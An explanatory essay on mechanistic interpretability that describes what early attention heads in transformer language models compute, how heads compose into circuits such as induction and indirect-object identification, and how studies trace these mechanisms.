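An attention head can respond only to information already in the residual stream. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream in the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token. For example, the vector at "bat" that enters the first layer is the same in "She swung the bat" and "She freed the bat", because it depends only on the token and its position. A first-layer head at "bat" can copy information from "swung" or "freed" that will help later layers identify the kind of bat, but the head can't respond to the kind of bat itself because no earlier layer has identified it.

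Attention heads in the first layer can do tasks that need only tokens and positions, but tasks that depend on meaning from context require at least a second layer.

### Position and content in the first layer

In GPT-2, the vector at position $j$ is the sum of a token embedding $t_j$ and a learned position vector $p_j$. (Most newer models leave position out of the stream and rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on it.) A head's score for position $j$ is then a content term plus a position term, and the softmax turns this sum into a product. Leaving out normalisation, and writing $q_i$ for the query at position $i$, the attention weight is

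$$a_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}\,r_{ij}}{\sum_{k\le i}c_{ik}\,r_{ik}},\qquad c_{ij}=\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot(t_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad r_{ij}=\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot(p_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens. If the position factor $r$ is four times as large for the nearer token and the content factor $c$ is twice as large for the farther one, the nearer token gets two-thirds of the attention.

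Most known roles of first-layer heads correspond to different shapes of these two factors. If $r$ falls off steeply, the head attends to the last few tokens, which is useful for recognising common phrases. If $r$ declines slowly, the head summarises the recent text. If $r$ is nearly flat, content determines where the head attends, which suits a head that finds repeats anywhere in the text. According to *positional kernels of attention heads*, heads in later layers have the same basic shapes, so the shapes alone don't distinguish early heads from later ones.

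### Attending to the previous token

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, searched for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. The test divides the attention a head gives to the previous token by the attention it would give if it spread its attention evenly. The heads that passed were mostly in the first four layers, and they formed within roughly the first 2 per cent of training.

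However, previous-token heads also appear beyond the early layers. OLMo 1B's strongest one is in the twelfth of its 16 layers. In GPT-2 small, *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) found eleven between the third and seventh of the twelve layers, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also places them mainly in the middle layers.

Several heads sometimes share the work of attending to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input. In the second layer, the head that attends most to the previous token gives it only about 60 per cent of its attention, and most of the other heads also attend to that token. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights,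 both spread over several heads, produce this behaviour. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, which may let the layer copy more than one head could, but the evidence for this is weak.

Other pieces of the same layer deal with layout and grammar. One pair makes the heads attend to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, at distances that vary by head. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this helps the model close brackets and track whether it is inside a quotation. Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems".

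### Joining the pieces of a split word

When a tokeniser cuts a word into pieces, the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2-7B does this. They took words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole and fed them in as two pieces. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state the whole word would have produced. Some splits work much better than others. The similarity is 0.91 when "poor" is split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 when "error" is split into "err" and "or".

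These two splits share their second piece, so any difference between the states at "or" must come from what attention copies from the first piece. In about 6,400 such pairs, Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at the second piece of the successful split and patched it into the failed one. In the model's second layer, this closed 53 per cent of the gap, raising the average similarity to the successful word from about 0.43 to about 0.7. Three heads accounted for most of this effect. The same patch between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6 per cent of the gap.

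The output of these heads points only very weakly towards the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine of about 0.05, so it would be misleading to say that they store words. A second set of pairs shared the first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, and patching the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53 per cent. The heads supply the identity of the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece to form the word.

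Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models. The process takes one to five layers in models that rotate their queries and keys, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. They suggest, but did not test, that the second kind needs more layers because it must first identify the previous token. The experiments cover only words that have a whole-word token for comparison. Models might process rare words and names differently, since tokenisers do split those in practice.

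### Detecting repeats

Two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer and one in its second attend to earlier copies of the current token. Balogh tested them on sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". At the repeated word, each head gave the earlier copy nearly half its attention, at least 50 times as much as it gave a random earlier word when nothing was repeated.

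Replacing the second "doctor" with a synonym such as "physician" reduced attention to the first "doctor" to 8 per cent and 1 per cent of its previous level in the two first-layer heads, and to 29 per cent in the second-layer head. A head that tracked the concept of a doctor should respond about equally to both words, so this is good evidence that the first-layer heads match tokens largely regardless of meaning.

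A fourth head, in the fourth layer, also passed the repetition test. Balogh reclassified it after a control experiment showed that it attended to earlier text just as much when the current token was new. Ablating the remaining three also affected the model's handling of new tokens, so they do more than detect repeats.

### Tracking position and summarising recent text

Some early heads track distances in the text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes one in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a line break to the previous line break. It computes the width of the current line, with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters. A model needs this width to place line breaks in fixed-width text. The same head also does two unrelated jobs.

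In GPT-2 small, half of the first layer's twelve heads summarise recent text. Their position factor declines exponentially over about 50 tokens, and their content factor doesn't depend much on the current token. Each head averages over so many tokens that the denominator of the softmax is nearly constant at a given position. The six heads together therefore write approximately

$$\sum_{j\le i} r_{ij}\,g(t_j),$$

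where $g$ assigns a fixed vector to each token in the vocabulary. The result is a "bag of tokens", which records roughly which tokens occurred recently but hardly anything about their order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" give nearly the same bag.

A bag of tokens can still reveal a lot about a text. Some neurons in GPT-2's first MLP respond to religious writing, to Spanish, or to British rather than American English. Without running the model, the approximation mostly predicted correctly whether such neurons would be active, though not how strongly. These predictions assumed that the current token was "the", and may be less accurate for other tokens.

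Information about the topic is therefore present from the first layer, but these six heads don't identify it. They average tokens the same way in a prayer as in a football report, and the MLP detects the religious text from the resulting mix of words. Of the other six heads in the layer, three attend mainly to the last five or so tokens, two are the repeat detectors that Balogh tested, and one has no clear role.

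### How local the early layers are

Most of these jobs involve nearby text. To test whether early layers in general work locally, researchers ran long prompts through a model, then ran only the last few tokens of each prompt. At each layer, they compared the final token's residual stream between the two runs. If a layer and those before it had used only nearby text, the residual stream at that layer would be the same in both runs.

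With five tokens kept, the two states were much more alike in the early layers than later. Their similarity declined gradually over about the first ten layers and then levelled off. A slowly changing stream would also look similar in the early layers, so the researchers ran a control that kept only the current token. The similarity was then much lower, even after the first layer, which means the first layer already brings in a lot of information from nearby tokens.

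Yet even ten tokens of context usually didn't reproduce the original state, so some information from further back must also arrive early, as we would expect from heads that average over 50 tokens. After the first layer, the match was very good for most ordinary words and word fragments, but clearly worse for punctuation and common words such as "the". This is possibly because the model has to join fragments before it can do much else with them, while it can immediately start using punctuation marks to collect information about longer passages.

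The early layers favour nearby text, but there is no clear cut-off. In the test, the similarity declined over the same layers whether five or ten tokens remained, and a decline in the first ten layers means that more distant text affects those layers too. The test therefore doesn't show that models finish processing nearby text before they turn to distant text.

### From literal matches to sound and meaning

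Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, can do more in later layers. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises the model's probability that B comes next. It relies on an earlier head to record which token came before each B. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often require the same token to appear twice, while those in the middle layers can work with looser matches.

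One of the looser heads matches rhymes. In one text, a line ended in "dream" and a later line ended in "gleam", which hadn't appeared before. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. The strongest pair matched the "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that followed an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit then copies the line break, as a literal induction head's would, making another one more likely.

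The loose matching therefore happens entirely in the QK circuit and depends on information that earlier layers have added. "Gleam" is two tokens in this model, so its sound isn't available until the model has joined them. Other heads of this kind match opposites, the first items of two lists, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages.

A different middle-layer head in the same model compares places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was in another. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", partly because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there. When Zambia replaced Ivory Coast, the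 attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A first-layer head couldn't do this, because the token "a" itself contains no information about Zambia.

These case studies come from one model, so the trend from literal to loose matching may not hold in others. In GPT-2 small, Balogh found literal induction heads only from the sixth layer onwards, so "early" induction is a feature of larger models.

It can also be hard to tell whether a head responds to meaning or to position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined ambiguous nouns such as "lamb" in Pythia-14M, a six-layer model. A head in layer 3 gave an average of 76 per cent of its attention to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". Over training, this attention rose and fell along with the model's ability to tell the meanings apart. But in "marinated lamb" the deciding word comes just before the noun, so a head that always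 attended to the previous token would also attend to it. Such a head could help the model distinguish the food from the animal without responding to meaning.

### Word meaning in early heads

Early heads still handle some meaning. A token's embedding already partly reflects the word's meaning, so a first-layer head that copies from "banana" also copies some information about bananas.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, provide a way to estimate how much meaning the embeddings contain. They measured how similar a model's internal activations are for pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. If $O$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair, their ratio is

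$$R=\frac{O_{\text{word}}-O_{\text{meaning}}}{O_{\text{both}}-O_{\text{neither}}} .$$

Here $O_{\text{word}}$ covers pairs such as a river bank and a savings bank, and $O_{\text{meaning}}$ covers synonyms. If the similarities were 0.8 for pairs sharing both word and meaning, 0.7 for the word alone, 0.4 for the meaning alone and 0.3 for neither, $R$ would be $0.3/0.5=0.6$. A positive value means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning.

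For GPT-2's raw token embeddings, $R$ is 0.71. An embedding doesn't change with context, so $O_{\text{word}}$ and $O_{\text{both}}$ are practically equal at this stage. Synonyms are therefore already about 29 per cent of the way from the similarity of unrelated words to that of identical ones. First-layer heads can use this much information about word meaning when they choose where to attend and when they copy. Balogh's repeat detectors show a slight effect of it, since they wrongly responded more often to new tokens whose embeddings were close to that of a token already in the text.

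The Jacobian lens gives noisy readouts in the early layers, which could mean either that the content is missing or that the lens is too crude to find it. We therefore can't use lens readouts to determine how much more meaning those layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the similarity scores that separate the early layers from the middle ones fit both explanations.

In the experiment with blended country names, when the input was an ordinary, unblended name, the country started to appear in the readout after only a few layers, well before the lens becomes generally readable. The lens can evidently recover some early content, but here that content was the word the model had just read. The result doesn't show whether meaning from the rest of the sentence was also there.

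### The same word or the same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio is mainly useful for catching a common mistake. A researcher who finds that a component responds similarly to two sentences about the same thing may conclude that it represents their shared meaning, when it is responding to a shared word. Across 407 ambiguous words and nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made MLP neuron activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. The same was true of attention head outputs at every layer.

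The effect is strongest in the early layers. In GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In Llama-2-13B, it falls from 0.91 to 0.26, although it rises temporarily in the middle layers. The word itself has more influence than its meaning throughout, but the influence of meaning grows in later layers.

Suppose an early head produces similar outputs for "a yellow banana" and "a yellow taxi". It could be tracking the colour or just the token "yellow". To find out which, a researcher could test "an amber taxi", which describes a similar colour with a different word, and "He was too yellow to fight", where "yellow" means cowardly. If the head produces a similar output for the sentence about cowardice but not for the amber taxi, it is tracking the token.

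Activations can carry a word's meaning even when the word itself has a large effect on them. Ait Hou and Hwa removed 50 directions associated with word identity from GPT-2's 3,072-dimensional MLP activations. On average across layers, shared meaning then produced more similarity than a shared word. In every layer, they also found neurons that clearly distinguish two senses of a word, including about 0.9 per cent of neurons in the first layer. Some neurons will have qualified by chance, because there were only 5 to 15 sentences per sense. Still, the first MLP comes after the first attention heads, so context could already have begun to separate the senses by then.

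The argument from the formulas holds strictly only for the first layer, where a head can't choose which tokens to attend to based on meaning that comes from context. For the other early layers, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the heads that researchers understand choose mostly by token identity, position and short local patterns. In any of these layers, the information a head copies can include word meaning.

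Many heads remain unexplained. Balogh identified 30 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small as repeat, previous-token or induction heads, and in several other small models Xu could identify specialised work in less than a fifth of the heads. The standard tests look for patterns of position and repetition, so they could easily miss a head that did something else. An early head devoted to colour is possible, but a researcher who proposes one has to show that it still responds to the colour when the word changes.

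## How an early head's output gets its role from later components

If a researcher found an early head whose output at "lamp" always showed whether the previous word was a colour, we still wouldn't know what the model does with that output. It can affect the next word only through later components, and two of them can use the same vector in unrelated ways because each reads the residual stream through its own weights. The head's own weights can show what it writes but not what that output is for, which is the main reason to describe early heads as parts of circuits.

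### Three kinds of composition

Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for cases where a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. A head uses the stream to form queries, keys and values, so there are three ways for this to happen. Let $o_j$ be what the earlier head wrote at position $j$, and $x_j$ the rest of the stream there. If $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$ is the later head's QK matrix, its attention score (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) is

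$$(x_i+o_i)W_{QK}(x_j+o_j)^\top=\underbrace{x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top}_{\text{no composition}}+\underbrace{o_iW_{QK}x_j^\top}_{\text{query}}+\underbrace{x_iW_{QK}o_j^\top}_{\text{key}}+\underbrace{o_iW_{QK}o_j^\top}_{\text{both}} .$$

In query composition, the earlier head's output changes what the later head looks for. In key composition, it changes which positions match.

Value composition leaves the attention alone and changes what the later head copies. Write $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ for the two heads' attention weights, and $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ and $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ for their OV matrices. The part of the earlier head's output that the later one passes on is

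$$\sum_j a^{(2)}_{ij}\,o_jW_{OV}^{(2)}=\sum_k\Big(\sum_j a^{(2)}_{ij}a^{(1)}_{jk}\Big)\,x_k\,W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{OV}^{(2)} .$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If one head attends from "lamp" to "indigo" with weight 0.9, and a head in a later layer attends from "is" to "lamp" with weight 0.8, together they carry information from "indigo" to "is" with weight 0.72, although neither attends from "is" to "indigo". Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head like this, because they change the attention pattern.

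The weights alone give a rough measure of how strongly two heads could compose. For key composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}(W_{OV}^{(1)})^\top\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product in the numerator becomes $W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{QK}^{(2)}$ for query composition and $W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{OV}^{(2)}$ for value composition. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would get.

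"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examined a two-layer model without MLPs and reported substantial scores only for key composition, between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads. Most heads didn't compose significantly. A software bug affected the original diagram of these scores, which has since been corrected. A high score means that one head can read another's output, but whether it does so in a particular text also depends on where both heads attend.

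### A colour word as an address

Key composition in that model produces induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. For example, the invented prompt "She bought the indigo lamp, then sold the indigo" should continue with "lamp". If each word and the comma is one token, the prompt has ten tokens. Let $t_w$ be the embedding of the word $w$, and $p_w$ a direction that stands for "the previous token was $w$".

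1. At "lamp", an early head attends to the previous token. Its OV circuit converts $t_{\text{indigo}}$ into $p_{\text{indigo}}$, so the stream at "lamp" becomes $t_{\text{lamp}}+p_{\text{indigo}}$.
2. At the second "indigo", a later head forms a query from $t_{\text{indigo}}$. Its QK circuit gives a score of 5 where the query $t_w$ meets $p_w$ for the same word, and 0 otherwise. Only "lamp" matches, so it gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)\approx 0.94$.
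3. The later head's OV circuit ignores $p_{\text{indigo}}$ and copies $t_{\text{lamp}}$. If full attention to "lamp" would add 4 to that word's score, the head adds about 3.8.

Without the early head, all ten positions score 0, so the later head spreads its attention evenly and adds only 0.4. The early head therefore makes a large difference to the answer, but only because the later head uses "indigo" to find the right position and then copies something else from it.

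A probe for colour would succeed on the early head's output, since $p_{\text{indigo}}$ and $p_{\text{red}}$ differ from $p_{\text{seven}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$. Patching would also give a positive result, because replacing the head's output at "lamp" with its output from a sentence about a red lamp breaks the address match and removes the model's evidence for "lamp". The head would then have passed tests for both decoding and use, so "colour head" may seem a fair name for it.

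But if "seven" replaces "indigo" in both places, every step works as before, with $p_{\text{seven}}$ as the address. ("The seven lamp" is poor English, but the mechanism doesn't depend on grammar.) So the head handles a colour in the original sentence without representing colour in particular. Ablating it lowers the score of "lamp" by 3.4 points in either version. If a researcher found the same drop for colour words and nine other kinds of word, the head's specificity to colour would be 0.1 by the measure that Barez and colleagues propose.

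Elhage and colleagues tested real induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current one. Random tokens have no topic or grammar, so the heads must have been matching the tokens themselves. The eigenvalues of the heads' weights also fit this account. They were extreme both for copying the attended token and for matching identical tokens through the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues consider this statistic strong evidence of copying and matching, though not a perfect definition of either.

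The same early output can also have a different role. Suppose the text continues "The colour of the lamp is", and another later head attends from "is" to the first "lamp" and copies $p_{\text{indigo}}$, which a late MLP turns into the word "indigo". The early head's output is unchanged, but it now supplies the content of the answer.

### A repeated name in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, and researchers have been rechecking it ever since. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that do most of the work. The main route has three steps:

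- *Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) work at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and copy the information about position, which is value composition.
- *Name-mover heads* also work at "to". Because of what the S-inhibition heads wrote, their queries avoid "John", which is query composition. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

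Some induction heads also supply the position of the first "John". These heads depend on previous-token heads for their keys, so the circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", so they have no direct effect on the answer.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find the links. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced a head's output along one path, such as the path to the name movers' queries, with the head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names. The rest of the model received the original output. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that path had contributed to the preference.

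They also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. When they patched in outputs with altered position information, the preference for "Mary" fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So although a duplicate-token head responds to "John" appearing twice, the later heads use its output as a pointer to where the name first appeared and barely use the name itself.

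Wang and colleagues used the circuit to correctly predict a weakness in the model. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should make it choose "John" more often. With the sentence "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

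The circuit's 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for "Mary" when every other head was replaced by its average output. But removing the name movers reduced that preference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues searched for harder tests and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

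### What later studies changed

Later evidence supports the main links. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced credit for the answer backwards through GPT-2 small without patching, keeping the query, key and value routes separate. With the first layer excluded, all three kinds of link appeared in at least 95 per cent of the traces, on the route that Wang and colleagues named. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, but only about tenth among those feeding their keys.

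This method gave high credit to first-layer components, including those in the published circuit, whether or not a name was repeated. By contrast, the circuit's heads in the third to seventh layers appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues compare the first layer to a bias term, a constant that contributes to every prompt. A large contribution from a first-layer head is therefore poor evidence that the head does anything specific to the task.

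The circuit also accounts for the model's correct answers better than for its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15 per cent of those it gets wrong. In a separate test, adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised the agreement on errors from 14 to 75 per cent and hardly affected the correct answers. Some of the added heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition and name-mover heads, so the context had been influencing those heads through links missing from the original circuit.

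Removing everything outside a circuit can also change how the circuit behaves. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit did better than the full model on some variants of the prompt. The improvement was an artefact of knocking out the other paths, so the circuit's success in isolation doesn't prove that the full model works the same way.

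Other models solve the task with different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from one prompt to another, also transfer the first prompt's answer. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate.

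In its simplest form, the task doesn't require composition. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads to perfect performance on a symbolic version with six names and two fixed word orders. One head mostly raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the right name and lowered the wrong one. These first-layer heads write the answer directly, so a head's role depends on what else the network contains and what it has learned to do, rather than on its position alone.

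### Which features make a head attend

In a large model, researchers can't test every possible pair of heads by hand. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use QK attribution to find out why a head attends to a position. They first approximate the stream as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder. If feature $m$ has direction $v_m$ and strength $f_m(i)$ at position $i$, the attention score is

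$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_m\sum_n f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\;v_mW_{QK}v_n^\top ,$$

plus terms for the bias and for whatever the autoencoder misses. Each term pairs a feature on the query side with one on the key side. In the lamp example, the whole score of 5 comes from pairing "current token is indigo" with "previous token was indigo".

QK attribution explains the scores before the softmax. Since the softmax makes attention to each position depend on the scores at all of them, a full explanation of why a head attends to one word may also have to cover why it doesn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at those other positions but still have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

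*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already split up the attention scores of one name mover in GPT-2 small in a similar way. Only a few feature pairs mattered, and they matched name with name or position with position. Part of the head's query came from the two name movers in the previous layer, which had already copied the right name. A head that writes the answer directly can therefore also provide input to a later head.

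In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues used QK attribution on the middle-layer head that compares places. They call its behaviour same-set suppression, because the head attends less to things that belong with the current word. In 98 per cent of the 185 sentences about cities, it attended most to the foreign city. It also attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

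The head's weights produce this pattern by reversing a similarity. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average falls to −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero.

QK attribution also helped explain why the head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" in the text about a trip to Zambia. The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attended from "a" to that word, and found one whose OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the later head reads. This is key composition, as in the lamp example, but the feature represents a country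 instead of the previous token.

The attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", and to 0.10 for Lusaka, Zambia's capital. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so belonging to the same set explains only part of the drop. Luger and colleagues describe same-set suppression as one part of what the head does with places, because many examples from ordinary text don't clearly fit it.

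### Tracing the signals between heads

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model, without training an autoencoder. Their method, ACC++, splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

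$$s_{ij}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k),$$

where $u_k$ is a direction the head reads in the query, $v_k$ its partner in the key and $\sigma_k$ the strength of the pair. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends.
2. Split the stream at one of the positions into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each direction to get a list of candidate signals.
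4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals are the links to earlier components. ACC++ repeats the procedure on each attention head it finds. For the lamp example, suppose three signals contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score of 5, and the threshold is 0.2. Removing the strongest signal lowers the attention from 0.94 to 0.45. Removing the second lowers it to 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the method stops and keeps those two signals as links.

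On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this cut the average graph to 85 components, from 205 with an earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues then used a language model to describe each signal in words and test the description on other text. By a statistical criterion, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers call these interpretations suggestive, because another language model judged them.

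ACC++ also revised the indirect-object circuit. Name-mover head 9.9 (the labels count layers and heads from zero) receives very different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and an S-inhibition head writes the same feature at "to". Head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly" because the features match. When the correct name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the exact wording than with the order of the names. A single circuit diagram therefore averages over several mechanisms, even when they all use the same heads.

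ACC++ stops tracing at MLPs and doesn't show which earlier components led an MLP to write a signal, so it can miss early heads that act through an MLP. For example, when a model joins the pieces of a split word, the trace would end at the MLP that builds the word and leave out the early heads that supply its input.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, follow effects through both attention and MLPs. Their method starts from a single feature in a sparse autoencoder, not from a head, and asks which words the feature makes more likely. If $v$ is the feature's direction at layer $\ell$, the score of token $w$ is

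$$\mathrm{score}(w)=u_w\cdot\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J_M^{k})(I+J_A^{k})\Big]v ,$$

where $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ describe how the attention and the MLP in layer $k$ respond to a small change in their input. With one remaining layer, the product expands to $I+J_A+J_M+J_MJ_A$. The four terms are the direct effect, the effect through attention, the effect through the MLP, and the effect through attention and then the MLP. The logit lens keeps only $I$. The Jacobian lens also includes indirect effects, but it averages them over many prompts, whereas Query Lens calculates them for a given input. A companion formula works backwards to find which input words activate a feature.

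To test the output formula, Lee and colleagues set features to high values and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. In GPT-2 small, Query Lens identified 15 per cent of them and the logit lens 13 per cent. Its relative advantage was larger for features in earlier layers, where more components can alter the effect, but both methods did worse there. The gain was much larger on the input side, where Query Lens identified 39 per cent of the tokens that activate a feature most strongly, compared with 12 per cent for the best version of the logit lens. For an early head, it is therefore easier to find what activates its features than to find their eventual effect.

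Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace, which they call a channel. This would explain how one written vector can have several roles. They fitted a linear map from features to each later layer's response, and found that maps ending in the same layer overlapped more than maps ending in different layers. But they compared the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses. The subspace a layer reads from is the row space, so the result supports the idea only indirectly.

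### Heads with both a role and a meaning

The composition argument shows that a head's role depends on the later components that read its output. It doesn't show that the output lacks meaning, so a defender of colour heads can reply that a head may have both a role and a meaning. For example, two hypothetical heads might both attend to the previous token, with one writing $p_w$ for every word $w$ and the other writing it only when $w$ is a colour. In the sentence about the indigo lamp, both supply the same address to the same induction head. If "seven" replaces "indigo", only the general head still supplies one. The selective head therefore has a circuit role, supplying addresses, and its output also carries a specific kind of content.

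Real heads can be selective in a similar way. Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The circuit has the familiar two steps, but the heads that mark "Sally" as following "Aunt" attend mainly because a first name matches a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which an account based only on matching tokens would miss. Removing the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the later heads' keys stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted other typical aunts' names instead.

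When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", two kinds of match worked in parallel. One paired "Mary" with "the token after Mary", as in literal induction, and the other paired names of aunts and uncles with each other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds that query-key spaces contain separate low-dimensional parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which keeps track of which items belong together. Neither result shows that such content needs its own head. In their small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found no piece of the attention weights lying entirely within one head, although they treat this as only indirect evidence of shared computation.

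The closest case to a colour head comes from the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", but switches to "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does. Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", so the heads respond to the meaning of the colour word in this prompt. But the same heads also help the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so their role is the more general one of testing whether two things fit together.

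## Why heads and concepts do not match one to one

An attention head can do several jobs. For example, a head that compares "yellow" with "banana" and also helps to check sums doesn't match any one concept. Several heads can also share a single job.

### Counting heads, features and dimensions

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Feature dictionaries have far more entries than that. The one Luger and colleagues use for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 10 million, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention one with 16 million for a single layer of GPT-4. Dictionaries can be this large because a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) calls superposition.

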